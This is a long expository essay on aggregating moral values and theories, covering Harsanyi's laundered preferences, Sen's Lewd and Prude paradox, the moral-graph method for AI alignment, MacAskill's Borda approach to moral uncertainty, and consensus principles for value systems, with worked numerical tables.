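The utilitarian John Harsanyi proposed ignoring antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He held that utilitarians count people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't require helping him to hurt another. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences". He distinguished filters on the inputs to a collective decision from filters on its outputs, such as constitutional rights.

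For value systems, exclusion means that the rule gives every value on a fixed list a collective weight of zero, whatever the members submit. The designer then has to decide what happens to the weight that people had given those values. The town could also give a protected value a guaranteed minimum:

| Method | Cruelty | Security | Fairness | Score for flogging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop cruelty, rescale each resident's weights to 1, then average | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 | -0.33 |
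| Average first, then drop cruelty and rescale the result | 0 | 0.39 | 0.61 | -0.45 |
| Give fairness 0.2, then divide the other 0.8 according to the average | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.45 | +0.05 |

The first two methods reject the flogging but rank security and fairness differently. The first gives the seven residents a full say over the remaining values. The second leaves each of them only the 0.3 they hadn't given to cruelty, while each of the other three keeps a full 1. If the town objects to cruelty and not to the people who value it, the first method seems right.

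Both methods violate independence for weights, because security's collective weight depends on how much weight people gave to cruelty. They also violate unanimity. If all ten residents had the majority's weights, everyone would favour flogging, scoring it 0.64, but the consensus score would be -0.2, which is against it. No exclusion rule can avoid this, because only weighted averages satisfy unanimity for every possible action, and if everyone gives cruelty a weight of 0.7, every weighted average does too.

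The guaranteed minimum works like an imaginary eleventh resident who cares only about fairness and has 20 per cent of the influence. It keeps independence for weights but gives fairness some weight even if nobody supports it. It can also contradict a unanimous ranking. If everyone gives security 0.5, fairness 0.3 and tradition 0.2, the consensus gives fairness 0.44 and security only 0.40. A minimum weight makes unfair actions harder to justify, but it doesn't rule any of them out. For example, a minimum of 0.2 doesn't stop the flogging, and stopping it would take a minimum of about 0.25.

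A ban on values by name would be easy to evade, since supporters of cruelty could rename it "toughness" and keep the same judgement function. An effective exclusion has to refer to judgements, for example by barring any value that counts suffering as good in itself, which means the designer is openly making a moral judgement.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection to laundering. To decide which preferences to correct, we have to say what counts as being fully informed, or which conditions distort a choice, and we can't determine this from preferences alone. Laundering therefore needs an outside moral standard. Harsanyi could accept this, since he was open about his own standard.

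### Rights over particular choices

A right takes a choice away from the group. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, gives as examples what colour your walls should be and whether you sleep on your back or your belly. A majority may have opinions about these things, but the decision should be yours. Formally, a person has a right over two options if society ranks them as that person does, whatever anyone else thinks. Sen's condition requires only that at least two people each have a right over at least one pair of options.

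Even this conflicts with unanimity. In Sen's story, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and there are three possible outcomes: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) reproduces an account of their motives. Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd read it, because he thinks that is less dangerous. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude more.

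1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, so society ranks "nobody" above "Prude".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, so society ranks "Lewd" above "nobody".
3. Both men prefer that Prude should read it rather than Lewd, so by unanimity society ranks "Prude" above "Lewd".

The result is a cycle, as Econlib's account of the paradox also shows. Whichever option society chooses, it ranks another one higher. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this proof doesn't need independence, and it requires only that society have a best option, not a complete ranking. Adding a modest moral condition is therefore enough to create an impossibility.

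The unanimity in the third step is weak support for making Prude read the book. Prude wants to prevent corruption and Lewd wants to cause it, so they agree for conflicting reasons, as in Mongin's cases of spurious unanimity. If society counts only what each man wants for himself, Lewd reads the book, because he would like to and Prude would rather not, and the cycle disappears. Excluding meddlesome preferences can therefore make rights workable.

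Another reply is that people can trade their rights. Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude will read the book, and then nobody would have forced him. This seems reasonable for a single book, but a contract to read something for the rest of one's life would be harder to defend or enforce.

One could also hope that such preferences are rare, or choose a different idea of freedom. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* examines the republican account of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit compared with Sen's. It finds that the two accounts are formally very similar and that a version of the paradox applies to both. It also argues that some standard solutions, which restrict the preferences people may have, are not easily available.

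A consensus value system can't express a right through its weights, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain under one value can always make up for a loss under another, unless the other values have no weight. The town would have to state the right separately, for example by forbidding flogging whatever its score. In other cases the right could limit where the consensus applies. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) describes someone who thinks nudity is intrinsically wrong and wants their phone to block it. Combining all users' opinions to decide what that phone may show would violate the owner's autonomy.

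### Who chooses the exceptions?

Defenders of neutrality can accept that fairness is better than cruelty and still argue that someone has to write the list of excluded values, and that whoever writes it gains power over everyone else. Majorities have often called minority ways of life indecent, and a town with the power to exclude cruelty could later use it to exclude a minority's religious values.

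A vote on the list wouldn't solve this. The seven residents who value cruelty would presumably vote to keep it, and they might also exclude something the other three care about. If the town requires a larger majority for exclusions, somebody has to choose the threshold. At some point, the town has to rely on a decision that it can defend only with reasons.

But a neutral rule also depends on such decisions. Baum lists three: who counts as a member of society, how to measure their values and how to combine them. Society's combined values can't settle these questions, because there are no combined values until somebody has answered them. He also warns that designers can search the ethically defensible options for the one most likely to produce the outcome they want. An exclusion list adds to the opportunities they already have to do this.

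Under neutrality, how a value became popular also has no effect on the result. If the seven residents drove the other three out of town, cruelty's average weight would rise from 0.49 to 0.70. Baum discusses much worse cases. If a country built a powerful AI system to follow the values of everyone currently alive, a rival country that had spent its money on weapons could kill the builders' whole population, and the system would then follow the killers' values. Baum also notes that Indigenous peoples tend to give more moral weight to nonhumans and future generations, and that these values would probably have more influence today without past genocide. If AI systems count as members of society, someone could change the result by copying software.

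Baum calls all of these manipulation, a word he uses for any action that changes society's combined values in the direction the actor wants. This can include teaching ethics, which he thinks is usually good. Separating good manipulation from bad requires a standard that doesn't come from the combined values. For instance, if only living people count, killing someone leaves no member's values uncounted, so the objection to killing has to come from the law or another moral theory.

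One of his suggestions is a hybrid in which an AI system would aim mainly to maximize total experienced well-being, and follow society's values wherever this doesn't reduce the total much. That would rule out the worst results of manipulation, but it would also privilege one contested moral theory, which many members of society would reject.

Baum and Slavkovik (Kevin Baum, not Seth) similarly argue that combining people's opinions moves moral reasoning elsewhere, often out of sight, rather than replacing it. Their example is a platform deciding whether to remove the Vietnam War photograph "Napalm Girl". They score both options on three considerations: the photograph shows a naked child, is in the public domain and is historically important. Removing it does well on the first, is neutral on the second and does badly on the third. Keeping it does badly on the first and well on the other two.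 If an option needs at least two points in its favour, keeping the photograph is the only acceptable option. If a single point against an option rules it out, neither is acceptable. The considerations are the same in both cases, so the choice of rule decides the outcome.

Baum and Slavkovik don't conclude that groups should stop combining opinions. They ask for systems whose moral assumptions are explicit and open to challenge. (They also have an axiom called neutrality, but theirs means that adding a morally irrelevant consideration changes nothing.)

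A town could meet this demand with a weaker axiom, under which the rule treats all permitted values alike and the town publishes its reasons for excluding the rest. The town should decide the exclusions before it knows how many people hold each value, so that nobody can choose them to get a particular result. The designer still makes a moral decision, but residents can see it and argue against it.

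### The moral graph

Another approach is to ask the members themselves which values are better. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, do this with a "moral graph", a network in which arrows lead from values to wiser ones. They define a value more narrowly than usual, as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, and considers it part of living well to pay attention to. One value is wiser than another in some context if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other, because it clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it with further concerns. The procedure has four steps:

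1. The language model GPT-4 interviews each participant about how an AI assistant should answer a difficult question. If someone replies with a slogan, it asks about their own choices and what they paid attention to. It summarises the answers on a "values card" and merges cards that express the same value.
2. GPT-4 writes stories in which a person moves from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser.
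3. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second for that context.
4. PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages, scores the values. A value does well if arrows lead to it from other values that do well.

In one example, participants considered how to help a child with no motivation. They judged it wiser to spark curiosity than to instil discipline, because both are meant to lead to a sense of achievement and curiosity does so more effectively. They found neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment wiser than the other.

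The study involved 500 people, representative of the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each answered one of three questions, about abortion, parenting or the weapons used in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Their answers produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the arrows in its one small cycle and left about 4 per cent of conflicts unresolved. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their value's final position was fair.

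These numbers are encouraging about how people experienced the process, but they are weaker evidence that the winning values are wiser. An appendix describes the 89 per cent as participants who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim than that they thought their own value's position was fair. The small number of cycles isn't strong evidence of agreement, since 85 values form 3,570 pairs and the graph has only 100 arrows. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants.

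They also tested whether the graph reflects expertise. In 60 conversations about abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered having one. The value these participants expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, while its position by direct votes fell slightly. This is consistent with the graph reflecting expertise, but the result covers only one value on one question.

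The interview works as a filter like Goodin's. It removes slogans and purely practical criteria before any comparison, and it can also remove restrictions that a participant places on a value. One participant said that she could support helping people follow their religion only if they were Christians, and repeated this when the interviewer pressed her. But her card says that the assistant should help users adhere to their religious beliefs, without that restriction. The published card states a more tolerant value than she did, which makes agreement easier to reach but represents her less accurately.

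After the interview, the procedure treats cruel values like any others. If most participants thought a harsh value was wiser than a gentle one, the arrow would point to the harsh one. Klingefjord and colleagues quote Sen's view that social choice needs a broader base of information, and the graph does contain more information than a ranking. But the additional information is still participants' opinions, whereas Sen also wanted facts about the options to count, such as whether one involves torture.

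The final calculation is anonymous and neutral, since PageRank doesn't use the names of people or values. By design, it violates independence, because a value's score depends on arrows elsewhere in the graph. The graph isn't a complete ranking, as some values are unconnected.

Unanimity can also fail. Suppose everyone agrees that honesty is wiser than each of three other values, and that tact and candour are both wiser than honesty. In standard PageRank, a value passes on 85 per cent of its score, divided equally among its outgoing arrows. If each of the three lowest values scores 1, honesty gets 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55. Tact and candour each get 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 / 2 = 2.51. Honesty comes first, although everyone thinks two other values are wiser. A designer could avoid this by choosing winners only from values with no outgoing arrows.

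In their later work, Edelman and colleagues present the moral graph as one of several "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values are right. They acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. They compare the restrictions to a grammar. This comparison is only partly convincing, because their rules exclude "acquiring wealth" as merely a means, and someone who thinks wealth is worth having for its own sake would call that exclusion a moral judgement.

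## Do the axioms hold when moral theories, or the values within one person, do the voting?

A person faces the same problem as the town when her values favour different actions, or when she doesn't know which moral theory is correct. Her values or the theories act as the voters, and the actions are the options. Arrow's impossibility can still arise, but the reasons for accepting his conditions change, because theories can't be treated unfairly or misreport their rankings.

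### Cycles within one person

Kenneth May, who proved the theorem about majority voting between two options, also looked for majority cycles inside individual people. He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| Y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
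| Z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

X is better than Y on two of the three attributes, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. A student who chose by counting attributes would therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Seventeen of the 62 students (27 per cent) made these choices, while about eight would have done so by tossing coins. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used such evidence to argue that many people have preferences that no utility function can describe, even approximately.

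Most of the students avoided the cycle, perhaps because they cared mainly about one attribute or considered how large the differences were. The attributes weren't moral values, and the choices of marriage partner were hypothetical. But the experiment shows that some people do prefer whichever option is better on most attributes, and that their preferences then form a cycle, as Condorcet would have predicted.

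### Can a value rank actions in any order?

In *Natural Reasons* (1989), the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem doesn't threaten a person with conflicting values, because unrestricted domain is the wrong condition for values. Ana can change her mind about street cameras while the cameras stay the same, but how kindness ranks flogging a shoplifter against giving a warning depends on what each involves. Kindness could rank the flogging higher only if the flogging or the warning became something different. Each value therefore has only one possible ranking of any set of fully described actions, so only one profile is possible.

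This blocks the usual proof of the theorem, which depends on what the result would be if some voters ranked the options differently. In *Interprofile Conditions and Impossibility*, Fishburn (1987) calls independence an interprofile condition, meaning that it restricts how the results for different profiles can relate. It therefore rules nothing out when there is only one profile.

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there are many acceptable algorithms for combining these criteria but no neutral way to choose between them. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treats each criterion as a voter that ranks the rival theories. If Arrow's conditions are reasonable here, there is no acceptable algorithm at all for three or more theories.

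Okasha defends the conditions one at a time. Non-dictatorship may be the hardest to defend, since an empiricist could let fit with the data decide every case and use simplicity only to break ties. Okasha answers that real data contain noise, so the theory that fits them best may be fitting the noise. He also considers restricting the domain, since some profiles couldn't occur if greater simplicity always meant less accuracy. But he doubts that such trade-offs always hold or that they would exclude the right profiles.

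Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that unrestricted domain is inappropriate in a model he calls Toy Science. He argues this from the rigidity of some criteria, and his argument doesn't depend on trade-offs. For example, which of two theories is simpler depends only on the theories themselves, so no new observation can reverse their ranking. Fit with the data can change as data come in, so more than one profile is possible, but far fewer than Arrow's theorem assumes.

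Moral values seem rigid only if actions are described in great detail. Whether security favours street cameras depends on whether the footage leaks, which Ana may not know. If she listed "cameras with safe footage" and "cameras with leaky footage" as separate actions, each judgement would be fixed. But this removes some profiles by adding options, and a large enough set of options can make the impossibility result apply again.

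### Impossibility with a single profile

Restricting the domain is often not enough to escape Arrow's theorem. Le Breton and Weymark's *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* surveys what happens to Arrow's conditions under restrictions that are natural in economics. For example, if people choose between bundles of public goods and everyone prefers more to less, many profiles are impossible, yet the theorem still holds. Morreau accepts that some versions of the theorem require only a "rich" domain, and that these versions constrain the choice of theories in his model.

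Robert Parks proved another version that needs only one profile in 1976, as did Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng. They replaced independence with a condition called single-profile neutrality, which requires the overall ranking to treat two pairs of options alike if the voters order both pairs in the same pattern. They also assumed that the options are varied enough to include the patterns the proof needs.

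The argument is short when there are only two values. Every conflict between security and liberty has the same pattern, so neutrality requires the same outcome each time. Either security always wins, liberty always wins, or the two actions always tie. Three actions are enough to rule out the ties:

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | cameras, safe footage | cameras, leaky footage | no cameras |
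| Liberty | no cameras | cameras, safe footage | cameras, leaky footage |

The two values conflict over whether to have cameras, both when the footage is safe and when it is leaky. If both conflicts end in ties, each kind of camera ranks equal to having none, so by transitivity the two kinds rank equal to each other. But both values rank safe footage above leaky footage, so unanimity requires the overall ranking to do the same. One value must therefore win every conflict, which makes it a dictator. The argument doesn't require either value to change its ranking.

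Hurley therefore needed a second argument, that single-profile neutrality is also wrong for values because the right balance between two values can depend on the case. A camera at the station and a night-time curfew both set security against liberty, but the curfew takes away far more liberty, so someone can consistently support the camera and oppose the curfew.

A weighted sum allows the same combination of views, because it uses the size of each judgement as well as its direction. Okasha also prefers this escape and, following Sen, suggests measuring how well each theory does on each criterion and making the measurements comparable. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* develops a coarser alternative, which uses the same set of verdicts for every criterion. Boyer-Kassem (2026) continues this discussion in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*.

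Whether a person's values are rigid therefore matters less than whether she can compare a loss of liberty with a gain in security. With such comparisons, she can avoid the impossibility even if the domain is unrestricted. Without them, she may still face it even if there is only one profile.

### Moral theories as voters

A person's values may all be sound, but rival moral theories contradict one another. In 2016 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed treating the theories as voters, each weighted by the person's credence in it, meaning how probable she thinks it is that the theory is correct. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) develops the idea and recommends the action with the highest credence-weighted average score if the theories measure, on a common scale, how much better one action is than another.

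Some theories have no such measure. Kant, on their reading, ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but in his theory it is meaningless to ask which gap is larger. If all the theories provide only rankings, Arrow's theorem applies.

One response is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. For given credences, this rule, known as My Favourite Theory, satisfies unanimity and independence and, as Arrow's theorem requires, is a dictatorship. MacAskill and colleagues test it on a judge who is very confident that the defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him:

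| Theory | Credence | Ranking of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | guilty, retrial, innocent |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | retrial, innocent, guilty |
| Deontology | 31% | innocent, retrial, guilty |

Under My Favourite Theory she should convict, although two theories that together have 65 per cent of her credence rank conviction last. Every theory ranks a retrial first or second. Borda's rule, with each theory's points multiplied by its credence, gives the retrial 134 points, acquittal 96 and conviction 70.

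Borda's rule gives up independence but keeps Arrow's other conditions, unless one theory has enough credence to prevail on every pair of options. With three options, that takes more than two thirds of the credence. Such dominance seems acceptable, since a person who is nearly certain of a theory has good reason to follow it.

As with the town's values, removing one option can reverse the order of two others. MacAskill and colleagues think this matters less than it does in an election, where it encourages people to vote tactically, because someone who misreported a theory's ranking to herself would be deceiving only herself. They could have based the scores on all conceivable actions instead of the available ones, but then nobody could work them out. They tentatively prefer to use the available actions.

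### Updating consistency

Their main argument for Borda's rule is that it satisfies updating consistency, a condition that elections rarely test. Suppose a theory and the overall ranking both place one action above another. The condition requires the overall ranking to keep that order if the person's credence in the theory rises and her credence in all the others falls proportionally.

*Moral Uncertainty* illustrates this with Jane, a commander who has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital to distract the enemy, bomb an ammunition factory, go without any strike, or equip her soldiers with heavy weapons. She then hears new arguments for the strictest of five theories:

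| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | hospital, factory, no strike, weapons |
| Partialist consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | weapons, hospital, factory, no strike |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | weapons, hospital, no strike, factory |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/20 | factory, no strike, weapons, hospital |
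| Strict non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 5/20 | no strike, weapons, factory, hospital |

The Simpson–Kramer method is a majority-based rule that chooses the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. In the next table, defeats and Borda points are in sixteenths before the change and in twentieths after it, and the winners are in bold:

| Plan | Worst defeat before | Worst defeat after | Borda points before | Borda points after |
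|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 6 | 10 | **27** | 27 |
| Factory | 6 | **2** | 26 | 30 |
| No strike | 8 | 4 | 19 | 31 |
| Weapons | **4** | 8 | 24 | **32** |

When the arguments for the strict theory get stronger, Simpson–Kramer switches from weapons to bombing the factory, which that theory ranks lower. It does so even though weapons now beat the factory head to head, which they didn't before. Borda's rule instead switches from the strict theory's last choice to its second choice.

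Borda's rule never violates the condition. An option's new score is a weighted average of its old score and the points it gets from the strengthened theory. If one option is ahead of another on both, it is also ahead on the average.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options and enough voters, no rule for picking a single winner can satisfy the electoral version of this condition and also choose any option that beats every other head to head. The Kemeny rule and Tideman's ranked pairs therefore fail the condition, as does Simpson–Kramer. All three satisfy ordinary monotonicity, but that concerns a voter who moves an option up, not one whose weight increases.

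Other rules that award points by position also satisfy updating consistency, so MacAskill and colleagues add a condition called cancellation to single out Borda's rule. Cancellation requires all the options to tie if, for every pair, the person thinks each option is equally likely to be the better one. Suppose she divides her credence equally between a theory that ranks three actions in one order and a theory that ranks them in reverse. The middle action must then tie with the other two, so its points must be halfway between those for first and last place.

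Someone who dislikes moral risk might choose the middle action, which is never the worst. MacAskill and colleagues answer that people should be neutral about moral risk when theories assign numerical values to actions, and so should be neutral here too. Anyone who rejects risk neutrality in the numerical case has no reason to accept cancellation.

### Objections to Borda's rule

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that Borda's rule relies on numbers that the theories don't supply. It treats the step from murder to lying as equal to the step from lying to failing to help, though nothing in Kant's theory implies that they are equal. In reply to a related objection, MacAskill and colleagues say that the scores only serve to reach a principled decision and don't describe how theories compare. This answers the charge of misdescribing Kant, but it leaves cancellation,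 with its assumption about risk, as the only reason for making the steps equal.

The other problem is how to count options. In another of their cases, Sophie sees a runaway train heading for five people. She can do nothing, flick a switch so that the train kills one person instead, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She gives 30 per cent to each of two Kantian theories that rank doing nothing first. One ranks flicking and pushing equally, and the other ranks pushing last.

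The Borda score here is the number of options ranked below an action minus the number ranked above it, which allows for ties. Flicking the switch scores 50, doing nothing 40 and pushing -90. If Sophie can flick the switch either left or right, with the same effect, doing nothing rises to 60 and each way of flicking stays at 50, so doing nothing becomes the right choice.

This is the problem of clones again. MacAskill and colleagues solve it by giving each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1, and scoring an action by the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If flicking is split into two options, they share its original size, so the scores don't change.

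But the choice of sizes can decide the outcome. Flicking beats doing nothing only if pushing has more than 2/7 of the total size, even though pushing ranks last whatever the sizes are. Tarsney doubts that there is a natural way to assign sizes that keeps irrelevant facts from affecting the result. For example, if an action's size depended on how many bodily movements would carry it out, widening the footbridge would add places to push from, which could change Sophie's duty from doing nothing to flicking the switch. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, deals with clones differently, by letting the weights of the options used for comparison depend on the voters' rankings.

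Tarsney proposes a majority-based alternative, the uncovered set. Option A covers option B if A beats B head to head and also beats everything B beats. The person may choose any option that no other option covers. Adding a duplicate, such as a second way to flick the switch, doesn't matter because it beats only the actions that the original already beats.

In Jane's case, the uncovered plans are at first the hospital, the factory and the weapons. After she hears the new arguments, the strict theory's first choice, no strike, replaces its third choice, the factory, as one would hope. Tarsney claims only that his proposal mostly avoids the objection from updating. It also has a practical drawback, because it still leaves Jane with three of her four plans to choose from.

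Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises a problem about sequences of choices. He argues that My Favourite Theory, Borda's rule and several other methods can recommend choices that are together worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person takes seriously. Suppose she has equal credence in three theories and receives three offers, one after another. Each theory values them on its own scale:

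| Offer | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | +1 | -10 |
| Second | -10 | +1 | +1 |
| Third | +1 | -10 | +1 |
| All three | -8 | -8 | -8 |

When the only options are to accept or decline, Borda's rule picks the option backed by more credence, so she accepts every offer. Yet all three theories imply that she should have declined them all. She could avoid this by ranking whole plans instead of single choices, but only if she knew in advance which offers were coming.

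Bargaining between theories could also help. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. If the delegates knew about all three offers, they could agree to decline them. But delegates who bargain can also bluff, so the parliament needs voting rules that discourage such tactics, a problem that doesn't arise when theories are only rankings.

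### Axioms without people

Anonymity gives residents equal votes because they have equal standing, but theories have no standing. Giving a theory with 1 per cent credence as much influence as one with 60 per cent would ignore the evidence without treating anyone more fairly. Equal votes would also let someone increase a favourite theory's influence by listing more versions of it. Weighting by credence avoids this because the theory's credence is divided among its versions. Anonymity is even less appealing for the values within one person, since few people think thrift must count as much as kindness.

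A weaker requirement survives, namely that theories with equal credence have equal influence. Tarsney argues in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that the way a person combines theories should depend on their content, which puts even this requirement in question. Two versions of utilitarianism that disagree only about whether animals count share a scale for human welfare, so she can compare the stakes under each. She may be unable to compare the stakes under utilitarianism and Kant's theory, whatever her credences are.

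Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, treats combining rankings under moral uncertainty as a matter of one person's rationality, not of ethics or political philosophy. On this view, updating consistency, the counterpart of monotonicity for changing credences, needs no appeal to fairness. The argument for such conditions in an election is that people shouldn't damage their own cause by voting for it, while the argument for them with moral theories is about evidence. If Jane has learned only that the strict theory is more likely to be true, she has no new reason to prefer an action that it ranks lower.

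The condition protects less than it seems to, because new arguments seldom affect only one theory. An argument for the strict theory would probably also support the moderate one, which ranks bombing the factory first. Jane could then have a good reason to switch from weapons to the factory.

Unanimity is better justified for theories than for residents. Ella and Farid could both support guns because each was mistaken about a different fact, but a morally uncertain person applies every theory to the same factual beliefs. If one of her theories is correct and they all rank one action above another, the first action is better, whichever theory is correct.

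## Which properties made for moral values have been proposed, and do they work?

Researchers have proposed three main properties for combining moral values, apart from updating consistency, which concerns a person's confidence in moral theories. Minimal decision divergence requires the consensus to lead to decisions close to the members' own. Swap-dominance efficiency forbids a rule from choosing an option when another beats it in a very strong sense. Acceptability requires that nobody concede more than they are willing to. A rule can satisfy each of these properties, but the first depends on which actions are listed, the second rules out very little, and the third is trivial unless the number of separate agreements is limited.

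### Matching the members' scores

Abia Alonso and colleagues use participatory budgeting to explain minimal decision divergence. Each resident's value system would lead to some set of proposals being funded, and the consensus should lead to a set as similar as possible to all of these. They suggest measuring the distance between two value systems by how much the resulting decisions differ, but they don't work out a rule.

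An earlier version of the idea does come with one. In an unreviewed master's thesis, Abia Alonso (2025) proposed the value utility alignment principle, which compares scores instead of decisions. The consensus value system $V$ must minimise

$$\sum_i \sum_a d\big(\text{score}_V(a), \text{score}_i(a)\big),$$

where $i$ runs over the members, $a$ runs over a list of actions, and $d$ is a distance between two scores. The thesis assumes that members share their judgement functions, so only the weights need combining. It compares two rules:

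- The value-oriented rule picks weights $s_v$ that minimise $\sum_i \sum_v |w_{i,v} - s_v|^p$. This is the ℓp rule applied to weights that add up to 1.
- The action-oriented rule picks weights that minimise $\sum_i \sum_a |\text{score}_i(a) - \text{score}_s(a)|^p$, where $\text{score}_s(a)$ is the score that the consensus weights give to action $a$. (The full version also includes scores for not doing each action.)

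At $p = 2$, both rules give the mean. The value-oriented rule does so because the mean minimises squared distances. For the action-oriented rule, the squared gaps on each action are smallest when the consensus score equals the members' average score. Since everyone uses the same judgements, the average weights produce that score for every action. No other weights can do better on any action, so averaging already satisfies the principle.

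The two rules also agree when there are only two values. The gap between two people's scores for an action is then the gap between their security weights, multiplied by a number that depends only on the action. Small gaps in weights therefore correspond to small gaps in scores.

The rules can differ in other cases. Abia Alonso compared them on random groups of 2 to 10 members with 2 to 10 values, using lists of one to ten actions. At $p = 1$, with ten values and at least three members, the two rules never produced the same ranking. On average, between 2.8 and 5.3 of the ten weights differed by more than 0.02, which is a fifth of an equal share of the total weight. At $p = \infty$, between 0.9 and 2.7 weights differed by that much on average.

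### When several consensuses are equally good

Some of these differences may be arbitrary, because the action-oriented rule often has many best answers. In the thesis's toy example, for instance, three people each care about only one value: individual freedom, environmentalism or transport efficiency. The only action is commuting by private car, which scores +1 under freedom and -1 under each of the other two.

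| Setting | Best score for commuting by car | Published weights (freedom, environmentalism, efficiency) | Equally good weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | -1 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 1, 0 |
| $p = 2$ | -0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 |
| $p = \infty$ | 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

One action can fix the weight of freedom, but it can't determine how the remaining weight is divided between the other two values. The thesis argues that the answer is unique whenever $p$ is above 1, because the distance between scores has a single minimum. This makes the best scores unique, but different weights can produce the same scores. With four values, three of the weights are free, so determining them takes at least three actions.

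The thesis's application to real data has four values and only two actions. It uses the 2017 European Values Study, with 36 countries as members, and adds liberalism and conservatism to the two values that Lera-Leri and colleagues had used, religiosity and permissiveness. The weights for the added values come from how people place themselves between left and right. The actions are divorce and parenting by homosexual couples. The thesis reports very significant changes in the weights at $p = \infty$, but another set of weights gives both actions the same scores:

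| Weights at $p = \infty$ | Religiosity | Permissiveness | Liberalism | Conservatism | Score for divorce | Score for parenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-oriented | 0.285 | 0.215 | 0.237 | 0.263 | 0.237 | -0.058 |
| Action-oriented, as published | 0.257 | 0.090 | 0.341 | 0.312 | 0.219 | -0.072 |
| Action-oriented, equally good | 0.357 | 0.200 | 0.238 | 0.205 | 0.219 | -0.072 |

The published weights rank liberalism first and religiosity third, but the equally good weights rank religiosity first, so the town can't use the principle here to find out which values matter most.

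The published weights also have a more serious fault. By construction, religiosity and permissiveness together have half of the total weight in every country, but they have only 0.35 in the consensus. If an action scored +1 under both of these values and -0.8 under the other two, every country would favour it with a score of 0.1, but the consensus would be against it with a score of -0.18.

That action wasn't on the list, but unanimity can also fail for actions that are, as the fireworks vote shows. Grace, Hugo and Iris each supported the display with a score of 0.07, but the value-oriented rule at $p = 1$ opposed it. If fireworks are the only item on the list, the action-oriented rule matches the members' scores exactly and supports the display. Suppose we add three proposals for each of the six values, where each proposal scores +1 under its own value and 0 under the others. The median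 weights, which oppose the display, then have a total distance of 7.4 from the members' scores, compared with 8 for the average weights, which support it. The action-oriented rule now opposes the display, although all three members still support it.

The principle is more useful when members disagree about judgements. Ella and Farid both scored the gun proposal 0.2, but averaging their weights and judgements separately gave -0.25, which violates the principle. At $p = 2$, giving people more influence over a judgement when they care more about the value satisfies the principle, because it reproduces the average of the members' scores for every action. The thesis avoids such cases by assuming shared judgements, though it notes that the principle could be extended to them.

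### Matching the members' decisions

Perhaps a principle about decisions should count decisions. Suppose the town can afford either brighter street lights, which score +1 under security and 0 under liberty, or longer park hours, which score 0 under security and +1 under liberty.

| | Security | Liberty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 0.51 | 0.49 | lights |
| Second resident | 0.51 | 0.49 | lights |
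| Third resident | 0 | 1 | park |
| Mean | 0.34 | 0.66 | park |

The mean leads to a decision that two of the three residents wouldn't have made. To minimize the number of disagreements, the consensus can give security any weight above 0.5. Weights of 0.51 and 0.99 are equally good by this criterion, even though they would lead to very different decisions on other questions.

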